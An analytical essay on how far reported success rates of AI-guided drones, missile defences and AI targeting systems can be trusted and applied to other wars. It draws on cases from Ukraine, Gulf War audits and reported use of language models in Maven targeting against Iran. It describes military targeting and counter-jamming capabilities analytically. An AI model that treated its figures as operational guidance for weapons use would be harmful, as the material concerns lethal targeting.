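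The 90 percent was a score the software gave its own answers, and Simpson described a change of sensor data in a test, not a use in war. People sometimes retell this as a system that its makers expected to succeed 90 percent of the time but that managed only 25 percent in combat. Air Force Times, for example, refers to "real conditions". The software's own score is more worrying in one way than a measured success rate. If the testers had measured 90 percent on the first sensor, they would have known that the figure applied to that sensor, but a confidence score comes with every new answer, so an operator is more likely to believe it applies to the picture on the screen.

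The trial changed both the angle and the number of missiles, so it doesn't show which change made the software perform worse. Testing each change separately would have been an easy way to find out. Simpson blamed the training data but still wanted the Air Force to pursue the technology. Armies have plenty of overhead images of enemy missiles but few from other angles, which limits the obvious remedy of training on more angles. Developers therefore increasingly use artificial images generated from real ones to fill in missing angles, but a test on artificial images can't establish how well the software will work on real ones.

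### A drone built for the last war

Conditions can also change for hardware. The X2, the Skydio drone that struggled with Russian jamming in 2022, was built to US Army requirements from the previous decade. CSIS dates those requirements to the early 2010s and says they suited places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where there was little or no jamming. In Skydio's *From innovation to action* (2024), a recorded company talk, Mark Valentine, head of its government business, dates them to around 2015 and says the drones arrived in 2018 or 2019.

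Valentine also says the company expected the trouble. The drone's radio worked on only one band, and when donors asked Skydio to send everything it had, its staff were "pretty sure" the radio would not do well. They sent the drones anyway because people were dying, and the drones did poorly. This is Skydio's own account, given after the fact, but CSIS also reports the warning. The account is plausible because an engineer who knew that the radio couldn't change bands and that the enemy had powerful jammers could predict the problem without flight data from Ukraine. No one could have calculated the X2's success rate there beforehand in the same way.

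The successor, the X10D, has a multiband radio that switches channels when it meets interference, and it can navigate by camera when GPS fails. In July 2024 it passed a demanding jamming test run by Ukraine's defence ministry. It landed about 20 feet from its operator after flying for almost 30 minutes in rain that Valentine feared would blind its cameras. Even with all of Skydio's visits, the war was more than two years old before the drone passed this test. Shield AI needed eight months of changes in 2024 before its V-BAT passed Ukrainian jamming tests, according to Fortune (2025). A buyer who moves a system to a new war should probably expect a similar delay, and should ask who will pay for it.

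Skydio then had to decide whether success in Ukraine would count elsewhere. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, said in C4ISRNET's *Dronemaker Skydio hiring team in Ukraine amid strategy shift* that the US Army's requirements resembled Ukraine's but put less weight on jamming, and that the company would follow Ukraine where they differed. He called Ukraine the "proving ground" for small drones and argued that drones that survived there should be easier to sell to the American military, but conceded that this wasn't guaranteed. His reasoning is sound for jamming, because a drone that works under heavy jamming will normally work under light jamming too. It doesn't extend to conditions that Ukraine lacks, such as tropical heat or the deck of a ship.

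### Ukraine's data for its allies

Better data is one remedy for software that fails because it was trained on data from the wrong war. Ukraine has been opening its combat footage to allies since March 2026 (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). On 24 August, Britain signed an agreement to become the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, the platform that holds the data (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026). Denmark followed in November with a letter of intent on AI and data (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI*, 2026). Avengers AI Labs has about five million frames from cameras and infrared sensors, showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Partners may train models on the videos but can't take them off the platform.

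In *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that Ukraine's battlefield data are irreplaceable. American and Israeli combat data come largely from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker opponents, whereas Ukraine's come from a conventional war full of drones, the kind of war that most worries the Pentagon. People with combat experience label the data, and more arrive as the war continues. Steckler and Winter-Levy concede, however, that battlefield data lose value as conflicts change character.

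Results also lose value within a single war. Russian crews fit tanks with cages and improvised armour, and a model trained on older images may not recognise the result as a tank, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank that favours the sharing programme. This supports Ukraine's claim that fresh data are valuable, but it also suggests that a model trained in Kyiv this year will need retraining before anyone uses it in another war.

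The value of Ukraine's data to an ally depends mostly on which parts match the war the ally expects. Much of it is close to what Britain and Denmark would need, because they would most likely face Russian equipment in weather that isn't very different from Ukraine's. The data can also be a good match for more distant countries if they face the same weapons. Iran's Shahed attack drone, which Russia has used against Ukraine for years, also threatens the Gulf states, and CEPA reports that Ukraine sent more than 200 service personnel to the Middle East to help defend against Iranian air attacks. A model trained on images of thousands of Shaheds from every angle can already recognize the shape, although it may need new examples against sand and sea. In a war over Taiwan, neither the targets nor the background would match the data.

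Even within Ukraine, data collected for one task may not suit another. "Jack", who develops AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, says in Euromaidan Press's *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that spotting a Shahed at long range is a different problem from tracking a small quadcopter at 200 metres, and that night and day cameras also need separate training and evaluation. Another developer said there is enough raw footage, but too little of it is properly labelled. CSIS reports that Ukraine's Avengers team found that small models, each made for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single large one. Using specialised models is probably the right choice for the front, but such a model may perform worse on an ally's different drone or camera than its Ukrainian score suggests.

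The platform could also help measure how well models perform in new conditions. The Avengers team's labelling rules cover resolution and season, and a company can ask for footage that matches its own camera and altitude. A developer could therefore train a model without any winter footage and test it on winter alone, or leave out one region and test it there. If the model scores 80 percent on the regions it was trained on and 55 percent on the one left out, the 25-point drop is a first estimate of how much performance falls in a new region. The drop would probably be larger on another continent, since any two regions of Ukraine have more in common with each other than with the Philippines.

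### From the Black Sea to the Pacific

In discussing what Ukraine can teach them about a war with China, few American planners doubt that cheap drones matter. In an exercise in the spring of 2026, drone operators from a Ukrainian regiment easily defeated an American armoured brigade that had standard jamming and counter-drone equipment, according to Meduza's *WSJ* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The vehicles threw up clouds of dust that made them easy to find, and the organisers had to send "destroyed" ones back in as fresh units to keep the exercise going. The operators' skill evidently carried over to an opponent they had not fought before. But this was a land battle against armoured vehicles, the kind they knew best, and the report doesn't separate the operators' skill from the contribution of any AI their drones used.

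Jamming would threaten drones in a defence of Taiwan as it does in Ukraine, but Ukraine's most popular solution may be useless there. Many drones in Ukraine now trail a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block. Manson says planners do not expect this to work around Taiwan, where a drone might have to trail its cable over open water from a ship. The United States therefore wants drones that find and attack targets without a link to an operator. That is much harder, and she reports that automatic target recognition on such drones has not yet succeeded.

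People involved have told Manson that recognition could be less accurate at sea and still be good enough, because civilian ships would leave after a warning and everything left in a marked area would count as hostile. This is concept shift in the attacker's favour, since a blurred shape that might be a bus in a city would almost certainly be a warship. The argument only works if every fishing boat has heard the warning and had time to leave. Manson points out that this approach also does nothing to protect the attacker's own ships. If 5 percent of the vessels in the area are friendly or civilian and the software can't tell them apart, one attack in twenty will hit the wrong ship.

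The United States has used the war in Ukraine to test weapons meant for the Pacific. According to Manson, the CIA took early versions of armed, self-steering jet skis there, and one later washed up on the Turkish coast. One stray jet ski is not enough to estimate a loss rate, and a rate from the Black Sea would not apply off Taiwan. But the incident shows that an armed, uncrewed boat can drift out of its owner's control and reach a neutral country, and every navy that plans to use one should prepare for that.

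### What to carry over and what to measure again

The findings most likely to hold in another war are the kinds of failure that can occur. Once combat has shown that jamming cuts off a single-band radio, that a model trained on sandy terrain misses vehicles in snow, or that a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, engineers elsewhere can test for the same fault if its cause could be present in their war. A failure that never occurred in Ukraine could still occur elsewhere, because the conditions that cause it may have been absent there. For example, five million frames of fields and villages would reveal little about how a model performs in salt spray.

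Findings about supply and support also hold fairly well in other wars, especially findings about how much work a system needs. Training a single Maven algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Volunteers from the armed services did the labelling at first, but their work was inconsistent. The agency that oversees part of Maven now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. An army that enters a new theatre will need labelled images from there, and it can start collecting them before a war begins, as the Pentagon has done with Chinese ships.

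Success rates are the results least likely to hold in another war, because they depend on the terrain, weather, crews, enemy and mix of targets as well as the system. A buyer who has the rate for each condition can reweight the rates to match a new war, but can't do this if the maker gives only one overall figure. Comparisons between systems are slightly more likely to hold than the rates themselves, although they can also reverse, as the example of open ground and woodland shows.

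Engineers may also be unable to fix a system as quickly in another war. Ukraine's engineers work in the same country as the front and can get a new countermeasure, footage of it and complaints from the crews within days. A unit on a Pacific island would be thousands of kilometres from its suppliers, and its communications might be jammed. Slower updates would lower the average hit rate even if the terrain and targets were the same, as in the earlier example of a guidance module.

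## How well do reported success rates stand up to checking?

Adjusting a success rate for a new war is only useful if the original rate was right. One influential figure for AI-guided drones comes from a 2025 CSIS study, which concludes that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful engagements from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. Its evidence is that several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that these figures were correct.

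Their agreement is some evidence for the figure, because they know the drones well. But they may have been repeating a number that was already circulating, and the companies among them have products to sell. CSIS doesn't give the number of flights, the dates, a definition of an engagement or the systems the figure covers.

### Seventy to eighty percent of what?

The study's numbers don't fit together well. It says strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, reaching a success rate of 70 to 80 percent, which is right only if manual drones succeed about 20 percent of the time. If they succeed 10 percent of the time, the improvement is seven- or eightfold. The study also says one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine, which implies a manual success rate of about 12 percent. The 70 to 80 percent rate is only 1.4 to 2.7 times as high as the 30 to 50 percent it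 gives for highly skilled pilots.

The right comparison depends on who flew the AI drones. These drones were still scarce in 2024 and may have gone first to skilled crews. If those crews already succeeded 40 percent of the time without the software, it roughly doubled their success rate instead of multiplying it by five. The AI drones may also have flown easier missions.

What counts as a success is also unclear. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect AI-guided drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", not at a specific point on the target. If the figure for manual drones counted only targets put out of action, the two rates measure different things.

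The reported success rate of 70 to 80 percent is probably not a share of all launches, judging by Jajcay's record of flights without AI guidance. On his team, about 10 of every 53 drones that hit their target failed to explode. With that many duds, even software that brought every drone to its target would succeed only 81 percent of the time. A success rate of 70 to 80 percent would therefore require 86 to 99 percent of launched drones to reach their targets, even though some would crash or be jammed before the pilot found anything to lock on to. Other teams may have had better warheads, but it seems more likely that the interviewees meant only drones that had already locked on, or that they counted duds as hits. The figure could be accurate if they meant it in one of those ways.

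Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* reported the figure on the day the study came out, without mentioning any of these doubts. The article credited the number to the study's author, Kateryna Bondar, but didn't say that it was based on interviewees' agreement or that skilled pilots do much better than 10 to 20 percent.

Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. The article used the CSIS figure to forecast that a million such drones, each three or four times as likely to hit, would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if Ukraine bought two million drones again, and half of them were three to four times as effective as the rest, total hits would be 2 to 2.5 times as high, so the forecast was about five times too high even if the CSIS figure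 was right.

A year earlier, the same outlet had been more cautious. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* reported that neither side's AI drones seemed to have had a measurable effect. One journalist had noticed that the "target locked" message no longer appeared in videos from Russia's Lancet drones, and inferred that Russia had withdrawn the software. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, thought this was about right, but he had seen no independent confirmation and doubted there could be any. If outsiders can't establish whether the software was in use, they have little chance of measuring how well it worked.

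### Hitting a moving truck

CSIS also says two Ukrainian products can hit moving vehicles, ZIR at target speeds of up to 64 km/h and VGI-9 at up to 80 km/h. Later in 2025, however, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets. Bohdan, a pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting, called it "still raw, unfinished tech" that worked poorly against a vehicle on uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit, said the software could mistake puddles for vehicles and was most useful when a target was already burning.

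Both accounts can be true. A maximum speed describes the best a system can do, and one hit on a flat road may be enough to support it, while the soldiers were describing what usually happened. A buyer can't tell from "up to 80 km/h" how often the drone hits a truck moving at 40 km/h.

The soldiers gave no counts either, and they may have had unusually poor software. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the guidance company Twist Robotics, said Ukrainian units first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, but interest had collapsed by June. He blamed a company that sold cheap kits without training, and said units set them up badly. Sakharchuk has a commercial reason to criticise cheaper products, but if he is right, some of AI guidance's bad reputation came from one product and its users' lack of training.

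Six of the seven companies in Brave1's September 2026 trial passed, so several modules can now hit a moving vehicle on a test course, and the reports from 2025 are out of date on that point. The trial doesn't show how often ordinary crews hit moving vehicles with these modules at the front.

### Patriot's falling score

The best examples of thoroughly checked combat claims are older. During the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot batteries tried to shoot down Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia. According to Time, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, once put Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, and President George H. W. Bush put it at 41 out of 42.

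The official figure then fell repeatedly. The dates and overall rates in the next table come from *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by a panel of physicists.

| Date | Claim about the Scuds that Patriot engaged |
|---|---|
| During the war | 100% success |
| March 1991 | 96% success |
| May 1991 | 69% success |
| April 1992 | 59% success, with high confidence in 25% |
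| September 1992 | Strong evidence of success in 9% |

In April 1992, Davis (1992), in *Operation Desert Storm*, gave Congress the first public audit of a claim that the Patriot missile system had a success rate of about 70 percent. Auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO, since renamed) found that the claim rested mainly on two documents. One was a spreadsheet an officer had compiled from telephone calls to keep himself and his colleagues informed. He told the auditors he had never meant anyone to use it as an analysis of performance. In several cases, Patriot crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

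The other document, a draft report on ground damage, covered only about a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia. It relied on one engineer who spent 24 days there and reached each site days or weeks after the impact, often after someone had filled in the crater. The report assumed Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone found damage on the ground, although some units had not looked for any.

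That assumption would have been risky even with a careful search. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up in flight and landed as duds, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*. When a Patriot had been fired at a Scud that landed as a dud, the Army counted the dud as evidence of a successful interception. The unengaged Scuds were effectively a comparison group, and they showed that duds could occur without Patriot.

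Crews had also received misleading signals. Patriot explodes near its target instead of hitting it, so a flash in the sky was weak evidence of a kill. The system's computer recorded a probable kill when a missile exploded at the target's predicted position, even though the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance needed to destroy a Scud. The committee found that at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriot launches were against debris or false targets.

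The Army's second study gave success rates of 40 percent in Israel and 70 percent in Saudi Arabia. With about 16 engagements in Israel and 28 in Saudi Arabia, the overall rate works out to about 59 percent, or 26 of 44. GAO auditors examined the cases in which the Army had most confidence. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of success in only about 9 percent of all engagements, or 4 of 44. Strong evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. In another 16 percent, the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close.

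The 9 percent is the share of Patriot engagements with strong evidence of a hit, though people sometimes treat it as the hit rate. The true rate could be higher, but it could also be lower, because the committee had doubts about even these few hits and a former Israeli defence minister said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

The evidence used by Patriot's critics had problems too. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, used television videos to count 24 clear misses in 31 attempts, and thought that none of the other seven had destroyed a warhead. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) concluded that these videos were not a reliable way to count hits or misses. The cameras took 30 frames a second, and the missiles' relative position could change by up to 70 metres between frames. A single camera also could not show the true distance between the missiles.

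Sullivan and colleagues agreed that the videos could not be used to measure exact distances, but found that they could still show large misses. A Scud at high altitude travelled about 67 metres between frames. Postol and his colleague George Lewis called an attempt a clear miss only if the explosion appeared at least three frames' travel, or about 200 metres, from the Scud. The explosion could have occurred at any moment between two frames, so the real distance might have been as much as 67 metres shorter. That still leaves a miss of at least about 130 metres, and a Patriot was lethal only within about 5 to 10 metres, so the videos could rule out a hit, though they could never prove one.

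The panel found most of the objections to the video analysis weak, and said the Army should have used the videos. Robert Stein of Raytheon, Patriot's main manufacturer, later published a long reply with Kantelis and Peter Zimmerman, *Response to Science & Global Security Article "Technical Debate over Patriot Performance"* (1999). Zimmerman had earlier argued in The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992) that Patriot was "modestly successful" in Israel, because the Scuds did less damage there than their record would suggest. He didn't extend this argument to Saudi Arabia, where the damage survey was incomplete.

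Better records would have prevented much of this dispute. Patriot crews did not routinely run data recorders, apparently because the Army feared they might cause malfunctions. The precaution may have been sensible in a war, but it meant that no later audit could establish the hit rate.

### The stealth aircraft's 80 percent

The F-117, an American stealth attack aircraft, was much better documented. The Pentagon told Congress that 80 percent of the bombs F-117s dropped in the same war had hit their targets. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) compared each hit reported in the F-117 wing's own database with the notes and video information beside it.

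Of 1,677 reported hits, 535 lacked supporting video or conflicted with other data. Some notes recorded that a bomb was a dud, had failed to guide, or had hit the wrong bunker. In peacetime training, the wing counted a drop without video as a miss and a bomb that landed more than 3 feet from its aim point as a gross error. During the war, it counted a hit if the bomb had probably harmed the enemy.

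GAO also counted planned strikes on which F-117s dropped no bombs when it calculated the success rate. This happened on a quarter of planned strikes, mostly because of bad weather. A planner has to include them to estimate the chance that a scheduled strike will hit its target.

| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Hits per bomb dropped, as reported | 80% |
| The same, if every doubtful hit was a miss | about 55% |
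| Planned strikes on which the aircraft dropped bombs | 75% |
| Chance that a planned strike hit its target | 41–60% |

The lower end of the range is a worst case, because some of the doubtful hits were probably real. The upper end is calculated with every reported hit counted as real, so the drop from 80 to 60 percent comes only from the choice of denominator.

The comparison with other aircraft also used inconsistent standards of evidence. Air Force analysts credited A-10 pilots with one tank for every three they claimed, and F-111F pilots with half of the tanks they claimed without good video. But the F-117 wing counted 96 hits with no video record. It justified accepting its pilots' word by citing the aircraft's superior accuracy, which the count was supposed to establish.

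Other claims from the Gulf War also confused different measures. The Pentagon reported a 98 percent success rate for Tomahawk cruise missiles, but this was the rate of successful launches. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf War’s Workhorse Weapons Lose Accuracy Points in Analysis*, a classified analysis found that slightly more than half of the missiles hit their intended targets.

Texas Instruments advertised its laser-guided bomb with the slogan "one target, one bomb". In a sample of 20 targets, GAO found that aircraft had dropped at least two on each, and four on average. The Pentagon replied that bunkers and bridges usually need more than one bomb even after a direct hit. Crews also sometimes attacked targets again because nobody had told them the earlier bombs had worked. So the number of bombs dropped overstates the number needed, though the slogan was still wrong for these targets.

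The Pentagon accepted that GAO's figure corrected "exaggerated information", but argued that even two hits for every five planned bombs were an enormous improvement on the past. GAO agreed that the F-117's accuracy may well have been unprecedented. *GAO Launches a Dud*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, attacked an earlier summary for suggesting that stealth aircraft and guided bombs had done no better than cheaper weapons. The Spokesman-Review reported the objection that the most advanced weapons couldn't be compared with older ones because they had faced the toughest defences. This is a good objection to ranking the aircraft by their success rates, but it doesn't provide evidence for the hits that lacked it.

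### Helsing's HX-2

Similar disputes have begun over AI-guided weapons in Ukraine. The German company Helsing makes the HX-2, an attack drone that Germany pays for and Ukraine flies. Helsing says the drone achieved hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*.

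In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Ukraine was holding off on new orders for the drones after problems in front-line tests. Only 25 percent of the drones had launched, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. The same article cites a later report by the German newspaper Welt about a Ukrainian document sent to Germany's defence ministry. The document recorded hits in 5 of 14 cases and attributed most of the failures to the drone's weaknesses, such as unstable video, rather than to Russian air defences.

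The drone hit in five of the 14 cases, a sample so small that the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 16 to 61 percent. Even so, the results from the test ranges did not carry over. If the drone had hit 95 percent of the time in those conditions, five or fewer hits in 14 would have been practically impossible.

It isn't clear whether the 14 cases include drones that failed to launch. If they don't, and if these drones failed to launch at the same rate as others, only about 9 percent of attempts ended in a hit. That estimate multiplies two figures that may come from different batches or months, which would make it invalid.

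Helsing rejects much of this. Its statement (Helsing, 2026) says that the front-line tests were successful, that Ukraine approved the HX-2 for use, and that the unit that tested it asked for over 1,000 more. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026), the company also denied that the drone had a high failure rate on take-off and called the officially documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging". Kyiv Post reported that Germany's defence ministry told reporters its management had not reviewed or approved the presentation Bloomberg cited.

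The requests for more drones may be genuine, and soldiers could reasonably want a drone that hits a third of the time if it reaches targets that others can't. But Helsing also said it was too early to draw conclusions about the HX-2's performance at the front. It later repeated this to DW and did not answer a question about the current hit rate. If there were too few flights to judge the drone a failure, its success can't be judged from them either. The crew that DW visited had picked a day with suitable wind and cloud, so even a log of every flight would need to include the weather.

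### Anduril, and the case for failing in trials

Anduril, an American company, has faced criticism over its drones' performance in both tests and combat. Reuters interviewed more than a dozen people and described a gap between the company's claims of battlefield readiness and the performance of some of its drones. It reported that two Altius drones crashed during US Air Force tests in November 2025. One fell 2.4 km, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. A Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, crashed during Army training in Germany in January 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor fault that it said it had fixed, but an Army officer said the aircraft still needed better power management in extreme cold, according to DroneXL (2025).

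Anduril defends itself by saying that it learns by trial and error. The headline of the Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reflects the same attitude. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, also told Semafor that established competitors were trying to damage a company that threatened them.

The argument about trials is valid but limited. A test programme in which nothing fails is probably too easy, and a crash on a range in Florida does much less harm than one in a war. If journalists treat every crash as a scandal, companies will have a reason to run easier tests. Two crashes are also weak evidence about reliability unless we know how many flights there were and what the engineers were testing.

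But this defence doesn't cover failures in the field after a company has called a product ready. Ukraine's security service stopped using Altius drones in 2024 because they often lost contact under Russian jamming and could not hit their targets, according to RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Anduril says its drones struck many Russian targets. Both statements could be true of the same hundred or so drones, and neither includes the number of launches. In March 2025, Britain signed a £30 million contract to send more Altius drones to Ukraine's navy. The navy may have expected less jamming over the Black Sea or an improved version of the drone.

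As further evidence against Western makers, DroneXL reports that 96 percent of the million drones Ukraine sent to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made. This is weak evidence of failure because most of those drones were cheap and disposable. A foreign drone that cost a hundred times as much could be excellent and still make up a tiny share of the total.

### Who benefits from a high or low number

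The companies that make these systems have the most obvious reason to report high success rates. Fortune links Shield AI's $5.6 billion valuation partly to early success in Ukraine. It also repeats the company's count of more than 35 missions and 200 identified targets there in 2025, but doesn't say how many missions failed or who checked that the targets were real.

Military units can gain equipment and prestige from reported hits. Governments that have paid for a weapon want to show that the money was well spent. After the Gulf War, the Pentagon cited the performance of stealth aircraft and guided bombs when it planned later purchases. The Army also paid Raytheon $520,000 to help analyse how well the company's own Patriot missile had worked. Raytheon's engineers understood the system best, but the arrangement gave outsiders a good reason to want the raw data.

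Critics have interests too. Rival companies can win contracts, journalists get more attention for a crash than for an ordinary flight, and opponents of missile defence had reason to welcome Patriot's failure. A motive is a reason to ask for the records behind a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

In each of these cases, the reported rate fell once somebody checked it. That doesn't justify halving every reported rate, because auditors and journalists tend to investigate claims that already look doubtful, and figures that passed a routine check would get much less attention.

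### Who can check

An operational test office can best check a claim before a purchase, because it can count every attempt and define success in advance. The 2025 cuts to the US office reduced its staff by more than its workload. According to GAO, even after a partial recovery it had nearly four programmes to oversee for each authorised civilian position, up from three before the cuts. Programmes dropped from its oversight list lost that independent check, and the office has no authority over German or Ukrainian purchases.

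Auditors can demand classified records but usually arrive late. GAO completed its classified review of the Gulf War air campaign more than five years after the war, and it could not reconstruct missing data, such as the F-117 tapes that crews had recorded over during the campaign.

Journalists are faster and can obtain documents that a maker or ministry would prefer to keep private. However, they often see only some of the evidence, such as the 14 HX-2 cases, and their sources choose what to pass on. Casualty monitors can find out what happened to people on the ground, but their records will not include a drone that lands in an empty field.

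### A ladder of evidence

A buyer can rank evidence about a success rate by how complete the record is and how independent the check was.

| Evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A statement without counts | The 70 to 80 percent for AI-guided drones | What counts as an attempt or a success, and when |
| A count of successes | Shield AI's 200 identified targets | How many attempts failed |
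| A count of successes and attempts | The HX-2's 5 hits in 14 cases | Whether the outcomes and counting rules were sound |
| The same count after an outside audit | The F-117's 41 to 60 percent | Whether another weapon would have done better |
| An audited record of all uses, with a fair comparison | None of the systems above | Whether the result will last or hold elsewhere |

Some evidence doesn't fit on a single step. Ukraine's points scheme checks each hit carefully but leaves out the misses. Israel's check of Lavender used a random sample, but the army that wanted the targets did the scoring. A claim near the top of the table can still be true, and it may be all a commander has when a decision can't wait.

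Better evidence need not be hard to collect. Helsing says it delivers several hundred HX-2 drones a month. A log of 200 launches would be enough to estimate the hit rate to within about 7 percentage points, if the launches were reasonably independent and everyone agreed beforehand on what counted as a hit. The company and the Ukrainian military could show the log to an outside auditor in confidence if publishing the result would help Russia.

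## How does evidence from war compare with laboratory tests and staged release?

Analysts can answer most questions about a drone from a log of launches and hits, but it is harder to know what to count for a language model that helps staff choose targets. The 2026 war with Iran gave the US military its first large body of experience with such models in combat, and officials have mostly counted targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Over 38 days the campaign reached 13,000 strikes.

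### A thousand targets in a day

Both numbers measure throughput, the amount of work done in a given time. They would be the same whether every target was a missile launcher or one in ten was a civilian building.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. If planners could once prepare 100 targets a day and got two wrong, they would now get 20 wrong at the same error rate. To keep the number at two, they would need to cut the error rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. No publicly available figure shows whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same.

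In the American Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Such a reduction in staff matters a great deal to an army, but it also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake, and the quoted passage has no error rate for either cell. An unnamed official also gave Katrina Manson a figure for speed, saying that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision.

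Even the counts of targets and strikes are imprecise. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, spoke of "13,000 targets in 38 days", as DefenseScoop reported, but Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* refers to 13,000 airstrikes. The number of targets and the number of strikes would differ if some targets needed more than one strike. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, says Maven suggested hundreds of targets, whereas US forces struck about 1,000 on the first day. If so, some of that day's targets probably came from other sources.

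It is also unclear how much credit any one model deserves. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together. CSIS says language models let staff question the system in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief stated under oath that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had helped deliver 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Days into the war, Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) put the total so far at just over 2,000 targets, so these are probably the same strikes that other accounts link to Claude. Kane and Chaudhry report that until May only one company's models were cleared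 for the Pentagon's most secret networks, and CSIS identifies that company as Anthropic. Grok may have done useful work on other networks. But the AI chief made the statement to block a lawsuit over xAI's data centres, and the total is weak evidence about either model because it can be credited to both.

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House said every target was a legitimate military one, while news media documented destroyed civilian facilities. The school at Minab alone disproves the White House's claim, but it doesn't help much in estimating an error rate, because one known error in 13,000 only sets a minimum.

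The war showed more about what Maven lacked. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the war revealed a need for better planning over a 90-day period. Staff can discover a missing function like this by trying to do their jobs, without knowing whether a particular target was correct.

Adoption figures have the same weakness as target counts. The number of Pentagon staff using commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million by June 2026, but Rogelberg (2026) notes that nobody has established whether their work is any good.

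### "Not reliable enough" and "speed wins"

Two days before the war began, Anthropic's chief executive gave a very different assessment of the same technology. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. He wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" for this, and that such weapons also lack the judgment of trained troops and need guardrails that don't yet exist. (Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose models.)

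His objection does not extend to partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, which he supports. He accepts that fully autonomous ones may become vital, and says he offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. The Pentagon did not accept. Claude's use in Maven, where people approve the targets, fell within what Anthropic allowed.

Amodei gives no error rate for Claude and no threshold it would have to meet, so outsiders can't check his claim or tell when it stops being true. The claim still has some weight as testimony, because Anthropic knows its model well and the Pentagon was threatening to drop the company for taking this position. Anthropic also benefits commercially from a reputation for caution, but that is probably worth less than the contracts it risked losing.

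In a January strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". It required officials to arrange with suppliers to field the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It also told them to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

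The best argument for the 30-day rule is that older models make mistakes too. If a new model makes half as many errors as the one in use, every month of delay means a month of avoidable errors. But it is hard to find out whether it does, and a model that is better on average can still be worse at an important task, such as noticing that a record is out of date.

Thirty days could be enough for a useful test if the test already exists. Suppose experts can check 100 of the model's outputs a day against known answers. If they find no serious errors in 3,000 outputs over 30 days, they can be 95 percent confident that the serious error rate is below 0.1 percent. At 1,000 targets a day, that could still mean one serious error a day. If the experts had to split that month among models from eight companies, each model would get 375 checks, and the bound would rise to 0.8 percent, or eight serious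 errors a day.

The figure of eight comes from the Pentagon, which on 1 May raised the number of companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff and infrastructure to match. A presidential memorandum in June named assurance as one of its four pillars but assigned it no office or money. The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its main AI projects.

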